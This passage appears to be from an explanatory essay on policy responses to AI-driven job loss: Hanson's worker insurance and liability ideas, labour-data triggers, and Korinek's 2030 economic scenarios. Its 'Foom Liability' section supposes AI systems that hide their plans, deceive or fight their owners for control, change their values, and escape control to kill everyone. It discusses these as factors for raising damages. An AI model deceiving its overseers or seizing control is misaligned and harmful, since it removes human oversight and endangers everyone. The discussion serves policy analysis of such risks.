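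Suppose a share costs $100 and the workers' certificate sells for $5. If machines take most jobs, the worker gets a whole share for her $5. If they don't, she loses the $5, and an investor who paid $95 gets the share. The less likely investors think the event is, the cheaper the insurance becomes, so a worker can buy it without first deciding who is right about AI.

A rising price would also serve as a public warning, although it wouldn't equal the event's probability. If investors expected the funds to be worth three times as much in a world where machines did most of the work, a 5% chance of that happening could produce a price of about $14.

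Hanson calculates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. But $300 is the fair price for a single payment of $30,000, or one year's wages. To draw $30,000 a year indefinitely from a fund that returns 4%, a worker would need $750,000, and insuring that amount against the same risk would cost $7,500 a year. If returns rose to 10% after the break, she would need $300,000 and pay $3,000 a year. Full protection would therefore be expensive even if the risk were small.

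His suggested trigger, a fall in the participation rate, also needs improvement. That rate includes unemployed people who are looking for jobs, so millions could lose their work without triggering a payment. Using the employment rate would fix this, but people would still receive nothing if the fall stopped just short of the threshold.

The main objection is that the insurance might fail in the situation it is meant for. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that mass unemployment could change society in ways that hurt insured people too. Hanson replied that society would suffer less if more people had insurance. That is a fair point about poverty and unrest, but a government in crisis might still not let people keep their funds. The design does remove the danger that an insurer couldn't find the money afterwards, because the assets exist from the start. Hanson says he has not yet persuaded anyone he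 knows who worries about AI to pursue the plan, and that regulations may prevent its sale to workers.

### Liability for near misses

Hanson's other proposal, *Foom Liability*, deals with physical and financial harm. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Nobody could sue afterwards. But Hanson expects many near misses for every such disaster, for instance when a system tries to hide its plans and fails. He would make the owners pay damages *D* that rise as an incident comes closer to the full scenario:

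*D* = (*M* + *H*) · *F*^*N*

*H* is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose the constants *M* and *F*. *N* is the number of warning features that contributed to the harm, out of eight:

- self-improvement
- acting as an agent
- a wide range of tasks
- intentional deception
- negligent monitoring by the owner
- greatly changed values
- fighting the owner for control
- stealing other people's property

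If *M* and *H* are both $10 million and *F* is 2, an incident with three of these features would cost the owner $160 million, and one with all eight would cost $5.1 billion. Owners would have to pay no matter how careful they had been, as people who use dynamite or keep tigers already must by law. They would also have to carry insurance.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains why ordinary damages would not be enough. A disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the developer would have no financial reason to guard against even greater harm. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research organisation, therefore proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, while the developer can still pay. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends similar measures for some AI harms.

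If the danger is small, few incidents will have many of the eight features, and the rule should cost little. Insurers might still charge a lot for a risk they can't estimate. A response on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, describes an initial reading of the idea as a near-total ban on human-level AI, but then supports it as a modest improvement over a pause, with the most ambitious companies insuring themselves against $10 billion to $100 billion of damages. Yudkowsky, who fears AI far more than Hanson does, said the rule might help if governments enforced it worldwide.

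The main objection to liability is that it can only deter disasters that tend to produce near misses. A system that hid its plans well might not cause any smaller harm before a disaster. Liability also does little for people who lose their jobs, because a firm doesn't normally owe damages for replacing workers with software.

### Better data and policies with a trigger

Better data would make waiting safer. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that the official American household survey is too small to track narrow age groups by their jobs' exposure to AI, so researchers rely on private payroll records. Studies disagree, and one found that unemployment had risen less among workers more exposed to AI. Anthropic's framework calls for more funding for statistical agencies, mandatory reporting by AI companies, and a small government unit to watch for early signals. A paper from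 the Carnegie Endowment also recommends better data, and trials of wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs.

These measures are cheap, but data protect people only if someone acts on them. A trigger shortens the delay between signal and action because legislators agree beforehand what will happen when a statistic reaches a certain level. Anthropic organises its proposals by the unemployment rate. At about 5%, governments would prepare and support retraining. At about 10%, they would expand unemployment benefits and other temporary help. If unemployment exceeded historical peaks, they would need long-term income support and new taxes, though Anthropic does not yet endorse specific policies for that case. The United States has had a trigger for longer unemployment benefits since 1970, but it can take effect late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly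 had to add emergency extensions.

Legislators might also choose the wrong statistic for a trigger. Korinek and colleagues ran a version of their extreme scenario in which wages adjust immediately. By 2030, pay in cognitive occupations (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) is 42% lower than it would be without AI. Yet total unemployment is only 3.1%, below its normal level of 3.8%, so an unemployment trigger would never fire. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, underemployment and workers' share of income, but a system with more triggers would produce more false alarms.

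### Planning without choosing a forecast

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their three scenarios, in which annual growth by 2030 ranges from 2.4% to 15.4%. A planner can instead assess how a policy would perform in each scenario.

| Outcome in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
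| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

A faster benefit system would help in both the extreme scenario and an ordinary recession, so it might be worth building even if there were no chance of a break. Permanent income support for much of the workforce is far harder to justify outside the extreme scenario. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so governments would have to start measures that take a long time to put in place before they knew which scenario was coming.

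The model has important gaps. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that it omits the fall in spending that would normally follow widespread job loss. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, reports that some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Planners also shouldn't rely only on scenarios published by a company that sells AI. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) offers alternative scenarios that combine faster productivity growth with different degrees of inequality, job displacement and income from capital.

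Scenarios can also show when a plan is affordable only with rapid growth. In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' total income at its level without AI, and everyone else would still be more than 20% better off. But Korinek and colleagues also describe a case where AI replaces many workers but raises productivity less, and capital is slow to expand. GDP is then only 7.2% higher than without AI, and fully compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of that gain.
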